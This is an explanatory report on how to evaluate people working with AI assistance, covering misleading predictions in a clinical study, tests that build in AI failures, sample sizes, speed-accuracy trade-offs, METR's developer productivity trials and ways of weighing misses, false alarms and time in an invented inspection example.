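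The AI did poorly on some patients whom participants without AI judged easily, so the two should have complemented each other. But when participants saw a misleading prediction for one of these patients, they consistently misjudged the patient too. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, and that participants couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong. They don't attribute the errors to laziness or to people deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

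The annotations were a kind of explanation, because they pointed to the data that mattered, but adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), this was true even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. Rayo attributes this to the display, which showed the prediction as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else. The experiment didn't test a less prominent prediction, so it can't show whether the annotations would have helped with one.

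The study is large, but it used only ten patients, so the results for the most accurate and the most misleading predictions come from very few cases. Most participants were undergraduates, and they rated records instead of treating anyone. The size of the harm in a real ward is therefore uncertain, but the study shows that misleading predictions can cancel out a skill that people have without the AI.

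It also shows how an average can hide such harm. If 95% of predictions were as good as the best ones and 5% were as bad as the worst, the midpoints of the two ranges (a 60% gain and a 108% loss) would give an average effect of 0.95 × 60% − 0.05 × 108%, or a gain of about 52%. A hospital that saw only this figure would conclude that the AI was a success, although it would leave one patient in 20 worse off.

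### Building failures into a test

The inspection desk could run a similar test by sorting parts by the probability the AI gave to the correct answer. At 95%, the AI's output is helpful, and at 5%, it is confidently wrong. The evaluator picks 100 parts at each of five probability levels and has separate groups judge them without AI, with AI but no explanations, and with AI and explanations.

| Probability the AI gave to the correct answer (invented) | Inspectors alone | With unexplained AI | With explained AI |
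|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 75% | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| 25% | 72% | 35% | 52% |
| 5% | 68% | 12% | 30% |

Inspectors do worse with the unexplained AI than alone once the probability falls to 50%. With the explained AI, they still do slightly better than alone at 50% but much worse at 25%. On ordinary days, nearly all parts would fall in the top two rows, where results with the two versions are almost identical.

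The table can also help a firm decide what to change. The firm could hide outputs when the AI is unsure, but this would only affect parts in the middle row. In the bottom rows the AI is fairly sure of the wrong answer, so the firm can't identify those parts from the AI's confidence. It would have to find out what those parts have in common, as in the example with stains, or train inspectors to judge such parts for themselves before looking at the output.

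The best failures to test people with are the mistakes the AI made in the capability check. Invented mistakes are easier to produce, but they may be more obvious than real ones, or wrong in ways that the AI never is. If the AI made too few mistakes in the check, the evaluator can collect more by running it on many more cases.

The test should include cases where the AI fails to raise an alarm. AI Frontiers gives an imagined example of a nurse on a night shift whose dashboard labels a patient "low risk". The nurse moves on to other patients, but the AI has missed a slow rise in the patient's heart rate. A test that makes people study every case would not reveal this problem, because the risk is that they won't look at the case. The evaluator can give people more cases than they have time to study, as many workplaces do, and let them choose which to examine.

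If the AI fails on every second case in a test, people will soon stop trusting it and will correct more mistakes than they would at work, where failures are rare. The evaluator can reduce this effect by testing many people and showing each of them only a few failures among many ordinary cases. The evaluator can also compare each person's response to the first failure with their response to later ones.

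Even a careful test can't include everything. Ohio State University, which offers the method for licensing on its page *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, claims there that it allows predictions beyond the tested conditions. That is plausible for harder versions of those conditions, since a score that falls steadily as the AI's predictions get worse will probably keep falling. It is less plausible for a kind of failure that nobody thought to include. Morey and colleagues themselves say that no test before deployment can cover the full variety of real situations. They conclude that fixing each failure as it turns up isn't enough, and that evaluations should help people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

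### Reviewing the AI's reasoning step by step

People can also prepare for unexpected failures by looking for flaws in the AI's reasoning before they rely on it. A team at Oregon State University tested this as part of the DARPA programme. Their paper, *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes a failure, which is a decision that a knowledgeable user considers inadequate, from a fault, which is the bad reasoning behind it. An AI can make a good decision for a bad reason, so a test that only scores its decisions may miss a fault that will cause failures later.

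Their AI played a strategy game built in StarCraft II, in which two players buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The explanation was a tree showing the moves the AI had considered and what it predicted would happen after each one. In earlier studies, the team had found that explanations alone weren't enough, because people still had to work out for themselves how to use them.

The team therefore adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army developed in the 1970s to assess human decisions. The review has seven steps:

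1. A facilitator describes the domain.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at a particular decision.
4. The person assessing the AI identifies what did happen.
5. The assessor describes why it happened.
6. The assessor writes down what they learned from this decision.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision, the assessor writes down what they learned overall.

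In the team's version, people predicted the AI's action before they saw the action or the explanation for it, so that they would think about the right move instead of going along with the AI's. The researchers did not test the effect of this step separately.

In the main experiment, all participants could watch the game and study the full explanation, but only one group followed the review. The participants knew this type of game but had no background in AI. The researchers had identified ten faults in the AI's reasoning. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that people who followed the review submitted an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 from the others (p < 0.0001). The review group also found a larger share of the ten faults, and a larger share of their reports described real faults,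 so they weren't just reporting everything. Khanna and colleagues add that the review group did better on each of the ten faults and were on average almost six times as likely to find any given one.

Both groups had the same explanations, so the difference came from how people used them. A test in which people receive explanations without any procedure for using them may underestimate what explanations can do. But the participants examined a recorded game and didn't have to make decisions with the AI, so the experiment shows that a review helps people find faults, but not whether they will override the AI at the right moments.

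At the inspection desk, a few experienced inspectors could review 30 or 40 of the AI's outputs in this way. If they found that the AI mistakes stains for cracks, the evaluator could add stained parts to the test and check whether other inspectors correct the AI more often after learning about the fault.

### How many failures a test needs

In a test of 1,000 parts, the explained AI is wrong on only 64, so the correction rate of 37.5% comes from 64 judgements and has a 95% interval of about 26% to 49%. Explanations appear to raise the rate by 17.5 points, from 20% to 37.5%, but the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 33 points.

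By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a difference between 20% and 37.5% takes about 100 independent judgements of wrong outputs in each condition. Since the AI is wrong on about 6% of ordinary parts, inspectors would have to judge about 1,600 parts per condition to reach that number. If the evaluator selects the wrong outputs in advance, and the correlation between one person's judgements is again 0.05, 15 people per condition who each judge 10 wrong outputs would be enough. Mixing in ordinary parts to hide these failures gives each person more work but doesn't require more people.

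The number of different AI mistakes matters as well as the number of judgements. In the circuit-board experiment, every worker judged the same five mistakes, which provides little information about others. A sample may also miss rare types of mistake. If one in every 100 of an AI's mistakes is of a particular type, a random sample of 60 mistakes has a 55% chance of containing none of that type.

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. Suppose people and the AI together inspect *n* defective brakes and catch every one. If the true probability of missing a defect is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

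(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If people make no errors in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on their error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If inspectors catch all of 100 defects, their true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that they miss fewer than one in 10,000, they would have to inspect about 30,000 defective parts without a miss. The approximation is poor for fewer than about 30 cases. After five successes in five cases, for example, the exact upper limit is 45%, but the rule gives 60%.

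A test that finds a few failures can still show that failures are rare, but it needs more cases than a test that finds none. The table gives the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

| Failures found in *n* cases | Upper limit on the true rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3.0 / *n* | about 300 |
| 1 | about 4.7 / *n* | about 475 |
| 2 | about 6.3 / *n* | about 630 |
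| 3 | about 7.8 / *n* | about 775 |

These limits assume that the cases are independent and resemble the ones people see at work. For example, 300 photographs of the same ten brakes would not count as 300 independent cases.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid a very large test by measuring the AI's mistakes and people's corrections separately. Suppose a firm wants to show that no more than one defect in 1,000 gets through because the AI misses it and the inspector doesn't notice. Testing this directly would take about 3,000 defective parts, with none getting through this way. But suppose the capability check shows that the AI misses at most 2% of defects, and inspectors correct all 60 misses deliberately included in a test. By the rule of three, inspectors fail to correct at most 5% of the AI's misses. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. Each limit has 95%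 confidence, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

The shortcut covers only defects that the AI misses, so the firm also needs to check how often inspectors overrule correct warnings. The shortcut also works only if inspectors are as alert at work as they were in the test. An inspector who saw several AI misses in an afternoon will probably watch for the next one, while an inspector who hasn't seen one for a month may not. The firm can check this by occasionally adding to the ordinary work a defective part that the AI is known to miss, provided that someone removes it before it leaves the factory.

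## Measuring time together with errors

In the invented example, inspectors catch 80 of 100 defects at 20 seconds per part without explanations, and 90 at 26 seconds with them. The extra time alone might explain some of the improvement, because most people make fewer errors when they slow down. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Similarly, a version of the AI that saves time may do so by making people careless. The evaluator therefore has to measure time and errors on the same cases.

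### Comparing curves

The desk's test recorded a single pace for each version. If inspectors without explanations would also catch 90 when they took 26 seconds, the explanations only slowed people down, and the firm could get the same result by telling them to work more slowly.

The evaluator gives each group of inspectors a different number of seconds to judge each part, with a timer on the screen. Because many inspectors will finish early, the evaluator plots the defects caught against the average time they actually took, drawing one curve for each version. The figures below assume that inspectors raise 50 false alarms per 900 sound parts at every speed.

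| Average time per part (invented) | Defects caught with unexplained AI, of 100 | Defects caught with explained AI, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 70 | 62 |
| 15 seconds | 76 | 74 |
| 20 seconds | 80 | 83 |
| 26 seconds | 82 | 90 |
| 40 seconds | 83 | 93 |

When both groups take 26 seconds, inspectors with explanations catch eight more defects. Inspectors without explanations catch only two more defects when they slow from 20 seconds to 26, so the extra time accounts for only two of the ten defects in the original difference. At 10 seconds, inspectors catch fewer defects with explanations because they spend their few seconds reading. The evaluator can also fix the number of defects caught and compare the times. Inspectors need 40 seconds to catch 83 defects without explanations and 20 seconds with them, so the version that looked slower in the original test reaches that standard in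 half the time.

False alarms rarely stay constant in practice, since a hurried inspector may flag anything doubtful. Psychologists often deal with this by plotting *d′*, a measure of how well someone tells defective parts from sound ones regardless of how readily they flag:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of defects caught, *F* is the share of sound parts flagged, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The desk's original results give a *d′* of 2.43 without explanations and 2.87 with them. A common formula for how *d′* grows with time *t* is:

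*d′*(*t*) = *λ*(1 − e^(−*β*(*t* − *δ*))), for *t* greater than *δ*

Here *δ* is the time before people do better than guessing, *β* is how quickly they improve after that, and *λ* is the level they would reach with unlimited time. An explanation that takes a while to read but contains useful information raises both *δ* and *λ*, which makes the curves cross, as in the table.

Each added deadline adds a condition for every version tested. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing 80 of every 100 defects caught from 90 takes about 200 independent judgements of defective parts per condition, so testing two versions at five deadlines would take about 2,000. A firm that can't collect that many could test just two paces, the one its production line requires and a much slower one.

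It is easier, but unreliable, to let people work at their own speed and compare their fast answers with their slow ones. People take longer over hard cases and also get more of them wrong, so slowness can look like a cause of errors. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of clinical annotation in which people spent more time on the cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong, but were still less accurate on them. Only randomly assigned deadlines can separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty.

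### What the clock should include

The clock should start when the case appears and stop when the person can no longer change the decision. This includes time spent waiting for the AI's output, reading it, examining the case, and correcting the AI's mistakes. The evaluator should also record time separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. Suppose inspectors with explanations take 24 seconds on each of the 936 parts the AI judges correctly and 55 seconds on each of the 64 it gets wrong. The overall average of 26 seconds would not show that the explanations made them slow down on the parts the AI got wrong.

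Errors also create work for other people after the decision. Suppose someone spends two minutes rechecking every part an inspector flags, and a fitter spends 30 minutes replacing each missed defective part found during assembly.

| Minutes of work per 1,000 parts (invented) | Inspecting | Rechecking flagged parts | Replacing missed defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 500 | 320 | 900 | 1,720 |
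| Inspector with unexplained AI | 333 | 260 | 600 | 1,193 |
| Inspector with explained AI | 433 | 280 | 300 | 1,013 |

The explanations add 100 minutes at the desk but save 180 minutes overall. They would save time whenever replacing a missed defect took more than 12 minutes. The calculation covers only defects somebody finds. A defective part that reaches a customer takes no more of the firm's time until the customer complains, so a total like this can make careless inspection look efficient.

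### Averages of uneven times

Decision times are usually skewed, because none can be less than zero seconds but a few can last several minutes. If an inspector spends 15 seconds on each of nine parts and 65 seconds on the tenth, the mean is 20 seconds and the median, the middle value, is 15. The median describes a typical part and hardly changes if someone goes to answer the phone. The mean is more useful for working out how many inspectors the firm needs, because total time is the mean multiplied by the number of parts. If explanations slow people down only on the hardest tenth of parts, the median may not change. Senoner and colleagues compared workers' median times on the circuit boards, and that comparison wouldn't reveal a delay on a few difficult boards.

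An evaluator should therefore report the mean, the median and a high percentile, such as the time within which people finish 90% of cases. The plan should say how to treat extreme times. Swaroop and colleagues removed people who answered at least three questions in under three seconds, and people who took much longer on one question than on the rest, which suggested a distraction. If a person runs out of time, the evaluator should count the case as unfinished, because deleting it would remove the worst cases from the slowest version.

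Percentage changes have a similar problem. Suppose a task takes one hour without AI and two hours with it, while another takes four hours without AI and two with it. Three reasonable calculations give three different answers:

- Total time falls from five hours to four, a saving of 20%.
- The average of the two ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, a loss of 25%.
- The geometric mean of the ratios is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so nothing has changed.

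Researchers often analyse the logarithms of times, which amounts to comparing geometric means and stops a few long tasks from dominating the result. It also gives a one-minute task the same weight as an eight-hour one, so a firm that pays by the hour should look at total time as well.

### Scores that combine speed and accuracy

Because two outcomes are harder to compare than one, researchers often combine them. Two common summaries are:

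- Correct decisions per minute = number of correct decisions / total minutes
- Inverse efficiency score = average time per decision / share of decisions that are correct

Better performance means a higher rate and a lower inverse efficiency score. The inverse efficiency score usually uses only the times of correct decisions, but the desk did not record those separately, so the table uses the average time for all decisions. The table also includes an imaginary employee who passes every part after one second without looking at it.

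| Condition (invented figures) | Correct decisions per minute | Time divided by accuracy | Defects missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 1.76 | 34.1 seconds | 30 |
| Inspector with unexplained AI | 2.79 | 21.5 seconds | 20 |
| Inspector with explained AI | 2.17 | 27.7 seconds | 10 |
| Employee who passes everything | 54.0 | 1.1 seconds | 100 |

Calculated this way, the two scores contain the same information, because each is 60 divided by the other (60 / 21.5 = 2.79). Both are better for the unexplained AI, although inspectors who use it miss twice as many defects, and both are best for the employee who misses every defect. The explained AI could not have scored better than the unexplained one, because at 26 seconds per part, even inspectors who judged every part correctly would have made only 2.31 correct decisions per minute.

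Part of the problem is that 90% of the parts are sound, so the share of correct decisions hardly reflects missed defects. Counting only the defects caught doesn't solve the problem, because inspectors catch more defects with the explained AI but take proportionally even more time. They catch 12.5 defects per hour with the explained AI and 14.4 with the unexplained one.

Psychologists have criticised these scores for other reasons. Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011), in *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, applied the inverse efficiency score to existing datasets. The score sometimes summarised the results better than time and errors did separately, but it usually increased the variance so much that it was less useful. They advise against relying on it without checking the underlying data.

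Liesefeld and Janczyk (2019), in *Combining Speed and Accuracy to Control for Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs(?)*, simulated people who differed only in how they balanced speed and accuracy. A good combined score should be the same for all of them. The inverse efficiency score and the rate of correct decisions both changed considerably with that balance, and the weight they gave to accuracy depended on how accurate people were. The balanced integration score, which expresses accuracy and time in standard deviations from the mean and subtracts time from accuracy, was fairly insensitive to the trade-off.

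A firm still can't use the balanced integration score to decide which version to install. Suppose the standard deviation between inspectors is 10 points for defects caught and 6 seconds for time. The explained version is then one standard deviation better on defects and one worse on time, so the two versions tie. If the standard deviation for time were 3 seconds, the explained version would score a full standard deviation lower than the other. The weight on time therefore depends on how much the inspectors differ from each other, when it should depend on what a missed defect costs and what an inspector's time is worth.

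A rate that combines time and errors is suitable when errors do little harm and someone will certainly catch them, as when a clerk sorts letters and the next office sends back the missorted ones. Otherwise the evaluator should report time and each kind of error separately.

### Interfaces that slow people down

If people make mistakes with an AI because they accept its answers too quickly, a designer could slow them down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people and three designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions. The first showed the AI's suggestion only on request, the second required people to give their own answer first, and the third made them wait for the suggestion. People using these designs accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who saw ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs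 that helped them most, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others.

Swaroop and colleagues later measured how much time such a design adds. Their participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to the aliens' symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI scored 0.70 on average, and its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine it recommended. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and one had to answer before seeing it. A fourth group got a random mix of the three.

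In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, and timers appeared on screen in alternate blocks. One timer counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, but people could keep working after it ran out. The table gives the averages with and without timers. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people gave as their own answer.

| | Score, no timer | Seconds, no timer | Overreliance, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, timer | Overreliance, timer |
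|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 63 | – | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| AI shown with the puzzle | 0.74 | 48 | 51% | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| AI shown after a first answer | 0.75 | 65 | 37% | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |
| Random mix | 0.70 | 61 | 59% | 0.65 | 44 | 65% |

Without timers, people who had to answer first took 17 seconds longer than people who saw the recommendation immediately. They copied fewer bad recommendations (37% instead of 51%), but their score was only 0.01 higher. Some must have replaced a bad recommendation with another poor answer, or rejected good ones. The drop from 51% to 37% may be partly chance, because Swaroop and colleagues report a significant difference in overreliance only between the answer-first group and the mixed group.

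These figures also show how a rate can mislead in a real experiment. With timers, the mixed group scored more points per minute than the answer-first group (0.89 versus 0.80), although its average score was ten points lower on a 100-point scale and it copied 65% of the AI's bad recommendations.

People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, so the blocks without a timer no longer measured their normal pace. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, each either always or never with timers. Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly in score, time or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the recommendation immediately were faster than the other people with AI but overrelied on it more, and the scores were still similar. Because a timer can affect how people work afterward, anyone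 testing several deadlines should give each person only one, or at least check whether the order matters.

The design that slows people down thus added no measurable time when people could take as long as they liked, but it did when they were in a hurry. An evaluator who tests an interface without a deadline could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a busy workplace. The results come from online workers solving puzzles with an AI that failed to recommend the best medicine 40% of the time, so the size of the effects may be quite different for professionals with a better AI.

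Other evidence that slowing people down helps is mixed, and extra time helps only if people use it to check something. Swaroop and colleagues cite one study in which people with more time were less likely to stick to the AI's suggestion when they knew better, and another in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance on the AI depending on the task and when the pressure began.

### Developers who thought they were faster

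People are also poor judges of how much time an AI saves them. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a study by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude models of the time.

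Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between the predicted and actual length of their tasks was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged the AI's effect on how long tasks took, which nobody can observe directly because a programmer never does the same task both with and without it.

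The trial measured time well because it held the quality of the work roughly constant. Programmers had to submit their finished work to the project, where another programmer usually reviewed it to a high standard, and the recorded time included any changes the reviewer asked for. The time spent after review differed little between tasks with and without AI, and the quality of the submissions looked similar, so the slower work was not noticeably better. Programmers also couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into three, because the tasks were fixed before the random assignment.

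Becker and colleagues also recorded the programmers' screens and labelled what they were doing about every ten seconds. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. Waiting took 4% of the time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, though the researchers found only mixed evidence for this.

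Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but this raw figure exaggerates the slowdown because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression on the logarithm of time, which gave the 19% slowdown.

The trial had only 16 participants, all of whom knew their projects unusually well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code, or later AI systems. Programmers reported their own time on each task rather than using automatic clocks. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they measured time in other ways, so the reported times seem to have been adequate, but the programmers wrongly believed that the AI had sped them up. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI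 really make coding faster?* that time savings are only one aspect of productivity.

### When people won't work without the AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more programmers refused to take part this time because they did not want to work without AI. The 57 who took part completed more than 800 tasks and earned $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150.

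| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 programmers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest that programmers worked faster with AI, but both intervals include zero. The missing data probably make the AI look less useful than it was. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR (2026) considers it likely that AI saved programmers more time by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its own data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

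The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the cases, as at the inspection desk, and by paying people enough that they finish the test under either condition.

Recording time also became harder because newer AI agents can work unsupervised for long periods, and programmers did something else in the meantime. Suppose a programmer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent, works on another task for an hour while the agent runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The agent's task took 30 minutes of the programmer's time but 90 minutes from start to finish. If the programmer records 90 minutes for it and 60 for the other task, the total is 150 minutes of work in a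 90-minute period. The evaluator should measure active time if the question is how much labour the work needs, and elapsed time if someone is waiting for the result. It is safer to measure the time and output of a whole session than to divide the session among overlapping tasks.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) solves several of these problems by giving everyone the same task. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that adapts an AI model to new data. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which METR describes as a speed-up of 1.8 times. Like the comparison between 20 and 40 seconds at the inspection desk, this one fixes the standard of work and measures how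 long each group took to reach it.

Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it measures the gain from a better model, not from having a model at all. It also covers only one task, in which the program's running time gives an immediate and unambiguous score. The method would be harder to apply to work whose quality takes weeks to judge.

### Asking people how much time they saved

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but they produce much larger estimates of how much AI speeds up work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour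 might count a week saved, although they would never have spent a week on it.

The researchers suspected that even the lower figures were too high. They examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. They could see the public output of two of the seven, and were confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the first trial. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

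Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports still higher estimates from Anthropic employees, who said in informal polls in October 2026 that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which had access to the company's internal data, called the polls very weak evidence because employees answered them with little effort and one person's speed isn't the whole company's. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

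## Weighing accuracy, time and other outcomes against each other

A firm choosing between systems should first check whether one is better on every outcome, because it can then choose that one without weighing outcomes against each other. At the invented inspection desk, inspectors with explanations miss the fewest defects, but the AI working alone takes none of an inspector's time. To choose between them, even with good measurements of time and errors, the firm has to decide how much time a caught defect is worth.

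### Ruling out options

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. The table gives the inspector's time in minutes per 1,000 parts and, for each option, lists the options that dominate it.

| Condition (invented figures) | Misses | False alarms | Inspector's minutes | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 30 | 90 | 500 | all four others |
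| Inspector with unexplained AI | 20 | 50 | 333 | either AI alone |
| Explained AI alone | 17 | 47 | 0 | unexplained AI alone |
| Unexplained AI alone | 15 | 45 | 0 | none |
| Inspector with explained AI | 10 | 50 | 433 | none |

The firm has ruled out three of the five options without putting a price on anything, which leaves two. If the law requires an inspector, the firm can't use either AI-alone option. Inspectors who use the AI dominate the inspector alone, with or without explanations, so the firm then has to choose whether to give them explanations.

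One option can dominate another in a sample by chance. The explained AI alone makes two more misses and two more false alarms than the unexplained one, a difference that could easily be chance. Dropping it as a stand-alone option is still safe, because the firm loses nothing if the two are equally good. It would be riskier to drop an option that is much cheaper to run over such a small difference.

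The result also depends on which outcomes are in the table. The AI alone beats the inspector with the unexplained AI on misses, false alarms and minutes. If a fourth outcome is added, such as the chance of noticing a kind of defect the AI has never seen, the AI alone may do worse on it and no longer dominate. The evaluator should therefore agree on the list of outcomes with the firm before the test.

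### Finding the break-even price

When no option dominates, the evaluator can express every outcome in one unit, such as minutes of an inspector's time:

Total cost = misses × *c*ₘ + false alarms × *c*ₓ + inspector's minutes

Here *c*ₘ and *c*ₓ are the losses, in minutes, from a miss and a false alarm. The firm may not know either figure, but it can work out the value at which two options are equally good and judge whether the real value is higher or lower, which is usually much easier than estimating it.

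Inspectors with explanations make 10 fewer misses than inspectors without them, raise the same number of false alarms and take 100 more minutes. Explanations are therefore worth having if preventing a miss is worth more than 10 minutes of an inspector's time. Counting the time for rechecking raises this threshold to 12 minutes, because somebody spends two minutes on each of the 10 additional parts flagged.

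Compared with the unexplained AI alone, inspectors with explanations make 5 fewer misses, raise 5 more false alarms and take 433 more minutes. Inspectors with explanations are the better choice if 5*c*ₘ is greater than 5*c*ₓ + 433, so avoiding a miss must be worth about 87 minutes more than avoiding a false alarm. At £30 an hour for an inspector, this difference is about £43, compared with £5 in the first comparison. A missed defect might cost less than £43 in a reading lamp and certainly costs more in an aircraft brake, so most firms could choose without a precise price.

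The break-even point depends on how common defects are. If 1% of parts were defective instead of 10%, explanations would prevent about one miss per 1,000 parts for the same 100 minutes, so preventing a miss would have to be worth 100 minutes. If half the parts were defective, two minutes would be enough. An evaluator who added defective parts to the test needs to recalculate the break-even point using the share of defective parts found in real work.

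The break-even figure is also only as precise as the test. With 100 defective parts in each condition, the 95% interval for the number of misses prevented runs from 0.2 to 19.8, even if the judgements are independent. The break-even figure could therefore be anything from 5 minutes to more than eight hours per miss prevented. The firm should base its decision on this range, not on the 10-minute estimate.

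Time is difficult to price because a saved minute is worth something only if the firm can use it. For example, the firm saves nothing when an inspector finishes early and then waits for the next delivery.

### Net benefit when people dispute the prices

Engineers, accountants and customers may never agree on what a miss costs. Medical researchers often have the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests, and one of their solutions is net benefit, which needs only the relative weight of the two kinds of error:

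Net benefit = defects caught − *w* × false alarms

The weight *w* measures how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. People find it hard to state *w* directly, so the evaluator can ask them for the lowest probability of a defect, *p*, at which they would want a part rechecked. Then *w* = *p* / (1 − *p*). Someone who answers 10% would accept up to nine false alarms to catch one defect, so each false alarm counts as 1/9 of a miss.

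The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 parts at four weights. The last row is the policy of flagging every part for rechecking.

| Condition (invented figures) | *w* = 1 | *w* = 1/4 | *w* = 1/9 | *w* = 1/99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector with explained AI | 40.0 | 77.5 | 84.4 | 89.5 |
| Unexplained AI alone | 40.0 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
| Inspector with unexplained AI | 30.0 | 67.5 | 74.4 | 79.5 |
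| Inspector alone | −20.0 | 47.5 | 60.0 | 69.1 |
| Flag every part | −800.0 | −125.0 | 0.0 | 90.9 |

With equal weights, the inspector with the explained AI and the unexplained AI alone tie at 40, because equal weights rank the options in the same order as accuracy does. Passing every part would score zero, which is better than the inspector working alone.

The inspector with the explained AI does better than the AI alone whenever a false alarm counts for less than a miss. Two managers who disagree about whether a false alarm counts 1/4 or 1/9 as much as a miss can still agree on which system to use. Their disagreement would matter only at extreme weights. Once a miss is more than 85 times as bad as a false alarm, rechecking every part is better than using either system.

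Net benefit usually leaves out the inspector's time. To include it, the evaluator divides the inspector's minutes by the number of minutes that avoiding one miss is worth, and subtracts the result from the net benefit. At a weight of 1/9, the inspector with the explained AI has a net benefit 4.4 higher than the AI alone, so the 433 minutes are worthwhile if avoiding one miss is worth more than about 98 minutes. Since everyone accepts the weight, the firm only has to settle that number of minutes.

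### Setting limits instead of prices

If nobody will say how much an outcome matters relative to the others, the evaluator can require the new system to be better on one outcome and set a non-inferiority margin for each of the others, as in the plan for aircraft brakes.

Margins imply an exchange rate between outcomes, even if nobody states it. The brake plan allowed 8 more seconds per part, or 133 minutes per 1,000 parts, and 10 more false alarms in return for at least 5 fewer misses. A firm that accepts this plan is willing to spend up to 27 minutes of an inspector's time to prevent each miss. Working out this rate is a good way to check the margins. If the firm finds 27 minutes absurdly high or low, it should change the margins before the test.

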